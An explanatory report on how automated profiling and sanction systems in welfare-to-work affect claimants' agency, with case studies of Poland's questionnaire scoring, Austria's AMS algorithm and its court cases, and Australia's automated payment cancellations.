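# Preserving claimant agency when automated systems guide employment and benefit decisions

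## How automated systems enter welfare-to-work, and what claimant agency means

Welfare-to-work programmes pay people who are out of work on condition that they take steps towards a job, such as applying for vacancies, attending appointments or joining a course, a rule known as conditionality. If an authority finds that a claimant has not met a duty, it can impose a sanction by suspending, reducing or cancelling the payment. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) notes that many wealthy countries have made unemployment benefit depend on taking part in such programmes since the 1990s. Caseworkers, the officials or contracted advisers who deal with claimants, once did most of the work of running these programmes. Employment and benefit agencies now use software for much of this work, including checking applications and flagging missed duties.

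Claimant agency is a claimant's practical ability to know how a decision is made, add facts to it, influence the options on offer, reach someone who can change the decision, and contest it before it does harm. Software can widen or narrow that ability, and a lot depends on which step of the claim it handles and what happens to a claimant who says no.

### One claim, step by step

Dana, an invented claimant, is 52 and has just lost a warehouse job after nineteen years with the same employer. No country handles claims exactly as described here.

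A claimant applies online, and software checks her eligibility by comparing her answers with tax, payroll and population records. Software can also decide the application. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77 per cent of applications to the Dutch child benefit scheme in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest, mostly possible frauds and cases with a foreign element where data were missing.

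The next step is profiling, in which a model combines facts such as Dana's education and work history into a score for her risk of long-term unemployment. Practice varies a good deal. Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in PES*, surveyed 32 European public employment services, the state agencies that register jobseekers and help them find work. In Norway, a computer proposes a category and a counsellor must confirm it. Estonia reported that its profiling is entirely digital.

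The service then suggests jobs or training. Finland uses an algorithm to match jobseekers' skills with vacancies on a national platform. The suggestions then become duties, usually in an individual action plan. Zezulka and Genin describe a caseworker using the risk score to draw up such a plan, which may require the person to make a minimum number of applications every month or take a course. German counsellors write the plan with the jobseeker, while Cyprus, Latvia and Romania told Jalvingh and colleagues that the process is fully digital.

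Once Dana has duties, someone or something has to check them. She might log her applications in an app, and a simple rule can count them. Whether she has looked hard enough for work is a different sort of question, and the OECD (2025), in *AI and the Future of Social Protection in OECD Countries*, points out that it calls for judgement. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.)

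A separate system may meanwhile select her claim for a fraud or error review. *Automating public services* (Dent, 2024), a briefing on British practice, describes such a tool at the Department for Work and Pensions, the UK benefits ministry. Two-thirds of the housing benefit claims it flagged were genuine, and those households were investigated unnecessarily.

If the record shows a missed duty, the last step is a sanction. Software can stop the payment directly or refer the case to a caseworker first. Either way, the outcome depends on all the earlier outputs, and a wrong entry can be hard to remove. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, staff could not always delete the code for a decision that the agency had withdrawn. In those cases, they could only add a note that the code was inaccurate.

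### Rules, scores and generated text

Welfare-to-work uses three kinds of technology, and public debate tends to call all of them AI. The oldest is the fixed rule, such as paying a set amount if the claimant has a child under 18. Zouridis and colleagues stress that the Dutch child benefit computers only apply rules of this kind.

Statistical scores are calculated from the records of past claimants. Australia built its profiling tool with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, while the Flemish employment service in Belgium uses machine learning on very large data sets. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, grants that such predictions are much more accurate than sorting people at random. They still put some people in the wrong band, and they don't show why anyone belongs in a particular band. Dana's score is based on how people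 with records like hers have fared, so it may not fit her.

Generative AI produces text. The OECD reports that several British councils have tried a tool that transcribes meetings with clients and drafts a list of actions for the worker to check. Not all chatbots are generative, since some only pick from prepared answers.

Jalvingh and colleagues counted 19 of the 32 European public employment services (59 per cent) as using some form of AI, and 17 as having AI chatbots. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news summary of the same survey, reports that 63 per cent use AI for profiling or matching. The share using AI for these two purposes should not exceed the share using it for any purpose, so the exact figure is uncertain.

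A system's power over a claimant depends less on how advanced it is than on whether its output takes effect by itself. A crude rule can stop someone's income, whereas Flanders, when Zezulka and Genin wrote, used its machine-learning scores only to help staff decide whom to contact first. In an automated decision, nobody weighs the individual case. In decision support, a person receives a score, flag or suggestion and formally makes the decision. The boundary is blurry in practice because that person can approve whatever appears on the screen. European and UK law have their own tests for where it lies.

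### Suggestions with a penalty attached

Suppose the system suggests a six-week forklift course and Dana thinks it is useless to her. The suggestion is advice if she can decline without penalty, but it works as an instruction if declining puts her income at risk, however the agency words it. Most people with rent to pay will then take the course.

Predictions matter more when benefits are conditional. In Australia, Carney explains, the profiling tool helps to determine how much help an unemployed person gets, and the payment then depends on complying with the programme allocated. A mistaken score can therefore give someone the wrong level of help and also put their payment at risk. Carney also shows that the same variable can help or harm a claimant, depending on how the score is used. Long service with one employer, like Dana's nineteen years, tends to make the next job harder to find. Counting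 it seems fair if it leads to an offer of optional extra training, but is much harder to defend if it leads to more duties and more chances of a sanction. The same applies to ethnic origin or country of birth. Carney cites a study of the Flemish tool which found that jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk.

Denmark shows that profiling can work without compulsion. The OECD reports that jobseekers there choose whether to use the profiling model, and that those who do can see its full results. The model does not automatically refer anyone to a programme, and caseworkers keep full discretion.

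### What a claimant can lose

The five parts of claimant agency can fail separately, so it helps to look at a concrete loss under each.

Claimant agency includes knowing how a decision was made. Dana's claim is rated high-risk and her payment is late. She asks why, but the caseworker doesn't know. Dent describes a British council that had bought a risk-rating system but could not find out the reasons for each rating, because the supplier treated them as confidential.

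*Adding facts.* Dana looks after her father every afternoon, but the online form has no box for that, and her plan requires her to apply for full-time jobs. Talking with a counsellor can bring out facts that a form misses. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appear to hold valuable private information about jobseekers that the algorithm does not use.

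*Influencing the options.* A claimant wants to retrain as a bookkeeper, but the matching tool works from her job history and lists warehouse jobs. The course she wants never appears, so she has no refusal to appeal. Software can limit caseworkers' options too. Carney recounts that welfare software in Ontario confined caseworkers to preset menus, and they resorted to complicated workarounds to regain some room for professional judgement.

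Dana gets through to a helpline, but the sympathetic person who answers can only read her the status of her claim and has no power to act on it.

The ability to contest a decision in time is the part of claimant agency that formal appeal rights most often leave out. If Dana's payment stops on the first of the month, her rent is due on the fifth and a review takes eight weeks, she may lose her flat before she wins and is repaid in full. Many people never get as far as a review. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated supposed overpayments by averaging people's annual income. By Carney's account, tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of its errors. The people who did appeal tended to have the money, knowledge or contacts to see it through.

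### From the caseworker's desk to the software team

Before computers, much of what happened to a claimant depended on the official handling the case. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats. Legislators write general rules, but a caseworker has to decide whether a particular applicant is employable or has a good enough excuse. Lipsky argued that these choices, repeated across thousands of cases, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Discretion is the legal room to make such choices in light of a person's circumstances.

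*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers reduced officials' discretion, using Dutch student grants as one of its cases. Officials originally knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each automated step required the step before it to be standardised, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer produced the decision. Students then began to enter their own data, so staff no longer had to type it in. The agency was on its way to becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which no official handles routine individual cases.

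Discretion moved to the people who design the systems, because someone still has to decide what a vague legal term means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student grant system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A designer's misreading affects everyone the system covers, while a caseworker's affects only one caseload, and claimants never meet the designer. By 2020, Zouridis and colleagues had found that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in the two old Dutch systems they studied, and that the remaining staff saw only the cases the software had rejected.

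### The case for automation

Decisions could also be unfair when officials had full discretion. The head of the Dutch grants department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Women got smaller grants because they could supposedly sew their own clothes. Software with no data on how a student arrived cannot base a decision on it, and a rule that gave women smaller grants would at least be in writing, so a court could strike it down.

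Subtler bias is common too. The OECD notes that caseworkers with too few training places may favour the people they expect to find work anyway, and may rely on group stereotypes to guess who those people are. Fear of such treatment can keep people from applying at all. AI could in principle flag biased decisions, though the OECD knew of no ministry in its member countries using it for that. Bovens and Zouridis cite older research in which decisions became much more legally accurate when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily, an early sign of what researchers call automation bias.

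South Korea's workers' compensation service automated 14 clerical processes and saved an average of 26 minutes per claim, according to eTrade for all, which cites the International Labour Organization. The yearly saving equalled the work of 41 full-time staff. But Dent reports that Bristol dropped a system for rating the fraud risk of benefit claims because it did not save the time its backers had promised.

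Higher take-up may be the best argument for automation. When a child is born in the Netherlands, the municipal record triggers a prepared child benefit application, and in standard cases the parents only have to check it. The payment rises automatically when a second child arrives. Parents don't need to know the rules to receive the benefit, and the system needs only linked records and fixed rules. Still, the OECD found that only 40 per cent of respondents across 27 countries thought that using AI to help process and approve applications was good for users.

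### Three safeguards that are easy to confuse

Agencies often respond to worries about automation by promising that a human will be involved. That promise can mean quite different things.

When oversight is built into the process, a person looks at the case before the decision takes effect, whether or not the claimant asks. Norway's rule that a counsellor must confirm each profile is an example. How much this protects claimants depends on whether the counsellor has the time, information and authority to disagree.

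Human review on request comes after the decision, when the claimant objects and a person considers the case afresh. It doesn't help people who don't realise something has gone wrong.

Dana could use a right to reach a human even when no dispute is in progress, to ask what a letter means or to explain that she can't manage the website. But it is a weaker right, because the person who answers may have no power to change anything.

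The Dutch system for traffic fines, which Bovens and Zouridis also studied, had only one of these three safeguards, human review on request. From 1990, cameras photographed speeding cars and computers turned the files into fines. No official looked at a case unless the driver appealed to the public prosecutor, so there was no human oversight before a fine went out. Drivers also had no easy way to reach anyone, because the collection agency at first wanted no contact with the public and left its telephone number off the notice.

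A benefit agency built the same way could truthfully tell Dana that a human would review her sanction if she objected. But her payment would already have stopped, and she would have to work out from the letter alone that she could object, and how. A telephone line would help her with the letter, but she would still need someone with the authority to restore the payment. To prevent the stoppage, someone would have had to review her case before the sanction took effect.

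## Poland and Austria: sorting jobseekers by predicted chances of work

Poland and Austria both built systems that sorted jobseekers into three groups and offered each group different help. Poland's system ran nationwide from 2014 until the government dropped it in 2019. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), piloted one from the end of 2018, but the data protection authority stopped it before its use became compulsory. The Polish system added up fixed points from a questionnaire, while the Austrian one used a statistical model. Staff in both countries were allowed to change the result, so both systems formally only supported their decisions. For claimants, the systems mainly affected access to courses and other help.

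### Poland's questionnaire

The Polish labour ministry introduced its scoring system in May 2014, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. An official at the local labour office interviewed the jobseeker and entered the answers into a computer. There were 24 questions, according to Eticas Foundation's *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people*. They covered the person's "distance from the labour market" and their "readiness to enter or return" to it. The software converted the answers into points and used these to assign the person one of three profiles.

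To give points for readiness, someone first has to decide how a ready person would answer. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, 2020) examines the values built into the questionnaire and its scoring. Those values applied in every Polish labour office, whether or not the interviewing official agreed with them.

A person's profile determined what help they could get. People in the first profile, whom the system rated closest to work, could mostly expect job offers and careers advice. The second profile gave the widest choice, including training and subsidised work placements. About a third of unemployed people were placed in the third profile, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, and the rules formally excluded them from most employment programmes. The main help open to them was special programmes for those furthest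 from work. An official who thought an ordinary training course would suit someone in this group had to change the person's profile before offering it.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the law gave claimants no right to learn how the system worked, which data it used or how those data affected the result. They also couldn't challenge the profile or demand that a person intervene, even though an official sat across the desk from them during the interview.

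The ministry also did not publish the method's operating principles or consult employers, unions and civil society groups about them, as it would have done for ordinary legislation. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, used freedom of information law to seek details. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Are the algorithms misleading?), point out that such secrecy often leaves nobody able to tell whether a model was applied correctly or rests on reliable data. A case study by Mazur found discrepancies between the Polish law and the profiling algorithm, some of which reflected political choices that went far beyond adapting a legal text for a computer. As with the Dutch student grants, people who never met a claimant made these policy choices while designing the software.

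Officials could override the computer, but they reportedly changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100. That figure alone doesn't prove that they approved profiles without checking them, since a very good system would also produce few overrides. But the questionnaire summarized a person's working life in 24 answers, and it is hard to believe that an attentive official would have disagreed with the result so rarely. Claimants had no right to an explanation of their profile or to challenge it.

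Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the rules on profiling, including which personal data officials could use, had to be set out in an act of parliament. The government had put them in a ministerial regulation. The tribunal did not find the scores inaccurate or the three profiles unfair, so parliament could in principle have written the same system into a statute. Instead, it removed profiling from the employment law in 2019.

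### What the Austrian model predicted

Austria was much more open about its method. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) documented the model's variables and estimating equation in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*. Their research firm, Synthesis Forschung, had built the model for the AMS, Austria's public employment service. The tool's full name was the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (labour market opportunities assistance system), but Austrians usually called it the AMS algorithm.

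The model made two predictions about each jobseeker. Marte-Huainigg (2020), in *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, a set of training slides for AMS staff, defines them as follows:

- The short-term prediction is the probability of at least three months of unsubsidised work within the next seven months.
- The long-term prediction is the probability of at least six months of unsubsidised work within the next 24 months.

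The AMS put jobseekers with at least a 66 per cent short-term chance of work in the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25 per cent in the low group, and everyone else in the middle group. Some fixed rules overrode these statistical results. Anyone with a promise of a job went into the high group, and everyone under 18 went into the middle group. The AMS also moved people aged 18 to 24 from the low group to the middle group, because Austria guarantees them training.

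The model's inputs were coarse. It used sex, three age bands, three citizenship groups (Austria, the rest of the EU, everywhere else) and two kinds of occupation, production or services. It also used three levels of education, which put university graduates in the same category as people who had only finished upper secondary school. Other inputs were health impairment, care duties and the state of the regional labour market, graded in five types. The remaining inputs covered the previous four years: the share of days in work, the number and length of earlier claims, and any AMS programmes the person had joined.

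The model had 96 versions, one for each combination of the two predictions, 12 points in a claim (from the first day to 48 months) and four populations. One population had complete records. The other three were young people, recent immigrants and people with fragmented careers, whose data had gaps. Each year the AMS reran the calculations on about 1.2 million past cases.

Even with that much data, many kinds of jobseeker were rare. Marte-Huainigg gives 81,000 possible combinations of characteristics, of which about 30,500 occurred in the records and only 7,700 occurred more than ten times. For people with an unusual combination, the model relied heavily on patterns learned from people who differed from them in some respect.

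### From coefficients to a group

The method is logistic regression, which Australia also used for its profiling tool. The model starts from a constant and adds or subtracts a number, called a coefficient, for each characteristic. The result is a score z, which the following formula converts into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A score of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, and higher scores give higher probabilities. In the equation that Holl and colleagues published for the short-term prediction at the start of a claim, the constant is 0.10. The coefficients for sex, age, care duties and citizenship are:

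| Characteristic | Comparison group | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | Under 30 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | Under 30 | −0.70 |
| Recorded care duties | None recorded | −0.15 |
| Citizen of another EU country | Austrian | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | Austrian | −0.05 |

Suppose Dana, the 52-year-old warehouse worker, registers in Austria. She is an Austrian citizen with no qualification beyond compulsory school, and she lives in one of the regions with the best job market. Her health is good and she has not claimed before. If her job counts as a service occupation, every other term in the equation is zero, so only her sex and age matter:

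z = 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.70 = −0.74

p = 1 / (1 + e^0.74) = 0.32

Her short-term probability is 32 per cent, below the 66 per cent needed for the high group. Whether she belongs in the middle or low group depends on her long-term probability, which is calculated with a separate equation. She would be in the middle group if that equation gave her 45 per cent, for example, and in the low group if it gave her 20 per cent.

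With the same record, a man would get 35 per cent in the short-term equation and a woman under 30 would get 49 per cent, so Dana's age lowers her score far more than her sex does. The calculation does not reflect how hard she is looking for work or how good she was at her job.

Dana's care for her father would probably not count. The AMS identified care duties from social insurance records of children and of formal leave to look after relatives, so it would miss an afternoon routine that she had never registered. The variable also applied only to women. Zezulka and Genin note that its defenders justified this as reflecting the "harsh reality" of who does the caring. Having children therefore lowered a mother's score but not a father's.

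That difference can move people across a threshold. A man with a short-term probability of 70 per cent would be in the high group. A woman with an otherwise identical record and a recorded care duty would score about 64 per cent and fall into the middle group. In Austria that could have got her more help, because the service planned to spend most on the middle group. Further down the scale, a lower score would have meant less help.

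### What a wrong prediction would cost

The AMS put the model's accuracy at around 80 per cent. Kern, Bach and colleagues note in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) that the figure was the same for women and men. They also report accuracies of 60 to 86 per cent for profiling models in various countries, so Austria's was fairly typical.

Any prediction of this kind produces some of those errors. If the model correctly gives 100 people a 20 per cent chance of six months' work, about 20 of them will find it, yet all 100 go into the low group. Similarly, about a third of the people with exactly a 66 per cent chance of three months' work within seven months will not get it, although the AMS planned to save money on the high group.

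Marte-Huainigg warned staff that an outdated entry, such as a job promise that had fallen through, could make a jobseeker's predicted chances too high or too low. A jobseeker whose file still listed such a promise would count as having high chances and might get little support until someone noticed.

Being placed in the low group did not reduce anyone's benefit, and AMS's *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a December 2019 script for answering clients' questions, told advisers to make this clear. People in this group would still receive job offers, and an outside contractor would offer them counselling, workshops and help with applications. They had to attend the contractor's information day but could decline its other services. Those who accepted would see their AMS adviser less often, while those who declined were promised at least one AMS appointment every four months.

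The low group kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade press report on the later court case. The percentage counts kinds of support, so it gives little indication of their value to a particular person. For someone like Dana, who has no qualification and may not be able to lift boxes at 60, a long course in a new trade could matter more than a dozen application workshops.

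### Who had the last word

The AMS always described the model as a second opinion. Advisers saw both percentages and the computer's grouping. They discussed the result with the jobseeker and could enter a different group, giving their reasons. In the script, the adviser assures the jobseeker that "my assessment always counts more than the computer". If the jobseeker still disagreed with the adviser, the adviser had to record that in the jobseeker's support agreement.

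Austria gave claimants more ways to see and question their rating than Poland did. They could ask for a printout of their chances and a list of the personal characteristics behind them, and could suggest that the rating was wrong. They could not have the calculation deleted or altered unless the underlying data changed.

The explanations were less informative than they seemed. The script let advisers name the two criteria that had most affected a client's rating, but Marte-Huainigg told the same advisers that the characteristics shown on screen only stood out and did not cause the rating. Around 30 per cent of clients had incomplete records and would get no such information. They included recent immigrants and people with interrupted careers, who might have had particular reason to ask for it.

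Advisers also could not override the fixed AMS rules on age and job promises. If an adviser disagreed with an outside contractor's assessment, the "perspectives check", the contractor's assessment took precedence. For 2020, the AMS performance indicators used only the computer's grouping and left out the low group when measuring whether training worked. If an adviser moved a low-rated client up and found her a suitable course, the office would get no credit for her success, so it had little reason to encourage overrides.

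Critics thought advisers would follow the score anyway, because appointments were short and accepting the computer's grouping took less effort than entering another one and writing down why. The data protection authority argued in court that the short appointments would have this effect, and the outcome of the case came to depend on that argument.

### Five years in court

In August 2020 the authority prohibited the AMS from using the system from 1 January 2021, when its use was due to become compulsory for advisers, unless the service had a proper legal basis by then. Its reasons appear in the later judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The authority held that combining people's data into a prediction creates new information about them, which a public body may do only if a statute clearly allows it. It also found a breach of Article 22 of the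 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. That article restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone. The authority accepted that advisers formally made the decisions, but noted that only internal guidelines provided for this and that some advisers might simply adopt the score.

The AMS appealed and won in December 2020. The Federal Administrative Court found a sufficient legal basis in the employment service's statute. It read Article 22 narrowly, as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. If hurried advisers routinely copied the score, that would be a failure to supervise them and would not make the system itself unlawful.

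Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It agreed with the lower court that the AMS could lawfully process the data for its public task. But two weeks earlier the EU's Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a later decision depends heavily on it. Under that ruling, the Austrian score could be an automated decision even though an adviser had the final say. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but it could still have mattered most in choosing the group.

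The court said it could not tell whether the Austrian system was an automated decision, because the lower court had never established how advisers would use the score or how much weight they would give to other factors. It noted that the employment service's statute contained no provision that would obviously permit such a decision, and sent the case back for a hearing. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, go further than the court did when they read the judgment as holding that the system was an automated decision.

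On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time after examining the advisers' role. PPC Land reports that it found their involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Several features persuaded it:

- An adviser always held a personal interview before assessing someone's chances, and training told advisers to look for things the model ignored, such as motivation, debt and housing.
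- The monthly recalculation could not overwrite an adviser's correction.
- Offices tracked how often advisers made corrections, so that managers could step in if someone accepted every score.
- Each office had a person to check doubtful ratings and an ombudsman for complaints.

The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation. The court answered that it saw no sign of advisers doing so against such clear instructions. That is limited evidence, because the system had run only as a voluntary pilot, and nobody had seen how advisers would treat the scores once they had to use them with every client under ordinary time pressure. Poland also let its officials change the profile, and they hardly ever did. Austria's safeguards were much better designed, but the ban prevented a full test of them.

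Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, leaving the authority only an extraordinary one. The AMS's victory changed little in practice. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, losing nearly all of a development worth around 2.5 million euros. AMS head Johannes Kopf said the service would not revive the system. He added that too much time had passed and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. An AI-based successor could still rely on the 2025 ruling if the AMS gave advisers similar powers.

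### Does it make sense to concentrate help on the middle?

The legal dispute was about who decides. Whether it makes sense to allocate help by predicted chances of work is a separate question, and it remains even if advisers use the score carefully.

By 2019 about a third of Austria's unemployed had been out of work for a long time, more than twice the share in 2009, and the AMS judged that its programmes were becoming less effective. A training place is largely wasted on someone who would soon have found a job anyway, and also on someone whom no course can help. So the AMS planned to spend less on jobseekers with high predicted chances of work and send those with low chances to cheaper outside counselling, which would free money and advisers' time for people in between.

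There is also good reason to think employment services could target help better. Zezulka and Genin cite evaluations that found employment programmes have a small positive effect on average, which varies a lot between programmes and between groups of people. Studies in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany found that the existing way of assigning people to programmes worked about as well as assigning them at random. An agency that could tell which programmes help which people would get more people into work for the same money.

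The trouble is that the Austrian model did not predict who benefits. It predicted who would find work, given the help that people like them had received in the past. The benefit of a course is a difference between two probabilities:

benefit = chance of work with the course − chance of work without it

Suppose one jobseeker has a 50 per cent chance of finding work without a course and a 53 per cent chance with it, while another has a 15 per cent chance without it and a 30 per cent chance with it. A policy of concentrating on people with middling chances would send the first person on the course, although the second would gain five times as much. The gains could just as easily be reversed, in which case the AMS would be right. A prediction of employment alone cannot show who would benefit more. Zezulka and Genin found no substantive argument anywhere that such predictions reliably estimate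 how well programmes work. The main defence of the policy therefore rests on an assumption that may hold for some programmes but not others.

If it is false, the people who lose are often those whom employers already treat worse. When clients said that the system discriminated against women, older people and people with disabilities, advisers were scripted to reply that the model only reflects chances in the labour market, and that the discrimination is partly in the market. That is a fair description of the statistics. If employers are reluctant to hire women over 50, an accurate model will give Dana a lower score, and leaving out her age would make it less accurate.

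But the answer covers only the prediction, and the AMS still had to choose how to use it. The same score can support opposite policies. Kern and colleagues point out that women would get more support because of their lower predicted chances if a service prioritised people with poor prospects, but could get less if it prioritised the middle. Their study, using German records, compared three rules for choosing whom to help: the 10 per cent at highest risk of long-term unemployment, the top 25 per cent, and the middle half. The rules had very different consequences for fairness. Flanders made roughly the opposite choice from Austria, using its scores to contact high-risk people first.

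The Austrian policy was milder than its critics sometimes suggested. Disabled people and those over 50 kept their access to support whatever their score, so Dana's age would have protected her access even as it lowered her score. The AMS said that most women fell into the middle group, and it aimed to give women 3.5 percentage points more of the budget. These exceptions show that the service did not fully trust the case for concentrating support on the middle group. It exempted some of the groups for whom that approach would have been hardest to defend, but not, for example, a 45-year-old immigrant with little schooling.

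A low prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Someone in the low group misses the expensive course, stays unemployed for longer, and then appears in the next year's data as further evidence that people like her do not find work. The model might look accurate throughout, and too few people like her would have taken the course to show whether it could have helped her.

An agency could test whether training helps jobseekers with low scores. It could offer some training places by lottery to those willing to take part, then compare the later employment of people offered a place with that of people who missed out. If the training made no difference, the agency would have a far better case for spending the money elsewhere.

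## Australia: automated penalties for missed job-search duties

The Polish and Austrian systems mainly affected what help a jobseeker could get. In Australia, software enforces jobseekers' duties, and a missed appointment can stop their income. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises people who repeatedly fail to meet their "mutual obligations", such as looking for work and attending appointments. The software follows fixed rules and does not make predictions about jobseekers.

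The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, operating as Centrelink, pays the benefits and decides whether to reduce or cancel them. Contracted employment services providers deal with most claimants.

Few claimants could manage for long without their payments. Most people on JobSeeker Payment, the main benefit, get between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's official investigation, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). One estimate puts the poverty line for a single adult at A$978 a fortnight.

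### From a Job Plan to a penalty

Suppose Dana, the former warehouse worker, claims JobSeeker Payment. She has to agree to a Job Plan listing her duties, such as a number of job applications, regular appointments and perhaps a course. The *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* gives her a fair amount of influence at this stage. She must be able to choose a plan that a person develops after communicating with her, and software may not approve its requirements. The person has to consider her skills, health, caring responsibilities and travel costs, so the afternoons she spends with her father should count. If DEWR also offers her an online plan, she can accept that instead, or return to the first option if she dislikes it.

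For most claimants, a provider's employee sets the duties. Almost a third of people in the main programme go online to agree to their duties and report on them.

If Dana misses a duty without a valid reason, she can get a demerit. Demerits move her through three zones:

1. Everyone starts in the Green Zone, with no demerits.
2. Her first demerit puts her in the Warning Zone. After the third, her provider interviews her to check whether she is capable of meeting her duties. After the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If either check finds that she isn't capable, she returns to the Green Zone.
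3. If Services Australia finds her capable, she enters the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the payment. She must then wait four weeks and apply again.

Missing a job interview can bring the next capability check forward. Dana can return to the Green Zone by meeting all her duties for six months if she is in the Warning Zone, or for three months if she is in the Penalty Zone. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, a cancellation usually comes at the eighth failure. Someone who returns to benefit after a cancellation starts again in the Penalty Zone.

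Providers make many of the early judgements, while public officials do the second check and consider excuses in the Penalty Zone. The software keeps the record throughout, and until July 2024 it also carried out the final cancellation.

A claimant can also lose the payment without going through the zones. Any missed duty can lead to suspension until the claimant meets a "reconnection requirement", such as contacting the provider. She then normally gets back pay. If she does not reconnect within four weeks, the payment ends. A claimant could therefore in principle lose her benefit after one missed appointment, compared with about eight failures through the zones.

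The rules on excuses are strict too. Say Dana's father collapses on the morning of an appointment and she rings her provider that afternoon. In the Penalty Zone, her excuse would not count under the Act because she did not give notice before the appointment, unless an official accepted that she could not reasonably have done so. She would need to explain what happened to someone with the authority to make that decision.

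### "Must" becomes "may"

Until April 2022, the Act required officials to reduce or cancel a claimant's payment if the claimant was in the Penalty Zone and had persistently missed duties without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may".

After the change, officials still had to ask whether the claimant had a reasonable excuse, but if she had none, they also had to decide whether a penalty was the right response. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day. That person might have no reasonable excuse, but cancelling the payment would achieve very little. Similarly, an official might conclude that Dana simply forgot an appointment, but leave her payment alone because she was about to lose her flat.

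The software did not change when the law stopped saying "must". After an official reviewed the case, decided there was no reasonable excuse and recorded that finding, the system still cancelled the payment immediately.

An official made a real decision about the excuse in each of these cancellations, but nobody decided whether to cancel. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the software did not allow for that decision and that officials did not consider it. A "confirm cancellation" button would not have been enough, because officials also needed to know that they had a choice and to have time to ask about matters unrelated to the excuse, such as housing.

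The law gave Australian officials a choice, but no official made it. This failure was more basic than the issue in Austria, where the legal dispute was about how much weight advisers would give to a score. It was also more basic than the issue European and UK law address with their tests for when human involvement is meaningful.

Automation was lawful in itself, because the Act lets DEWR's secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must make every discretionary decision. The Ombudsman's guidance advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one. However the courts rule, a program that cancels the payment every time an official records "no excuse" does not exercise discretion.

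The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law. This conclusion is a formal opinion, not a court judgment. DEWR says more cautiously that the decisions may not have been validly made.

### How two agencies missed the change

In April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, Services Australia asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean and called it "critically important" that the two agencies meet. After the meeting, DEWR repeated by email that the bill would support existing processes and not change them. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the point again. The government introduced the bill a month later.

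DEWR's teams misunderstood each other as well. The policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendment would mean in practice, and gave no advice on how it would affect automated cancellations. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that "the intent of the amendments was to better reflect existing practice and procedures".

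The explanatory memorandum partly supported DEWR, since it also reflected the belief that processes would stay the same. But Parliament had enacted a broad discretion, and the agencies had to apply the law as it stood. The Act's headings didn't make this discretion clear. In the version in force in October 2024, the subdivision containing the power is still titled "Compliance action that must be taken for particular failures", although the section below it uses the word "may".

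Routine checks were unlikely to catch the error. DEWR tested whether new software releases followed its business rules, but the rule on cancellations was out of date, so software that followed it would pass. Services Australia's quality checks looked for decisions that the law didn't support, but both agencies assumed that it supported the cancellations. To find the error, someone would have had to compare the software with the amended Act.

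### Who lost payments, and how long the repair took

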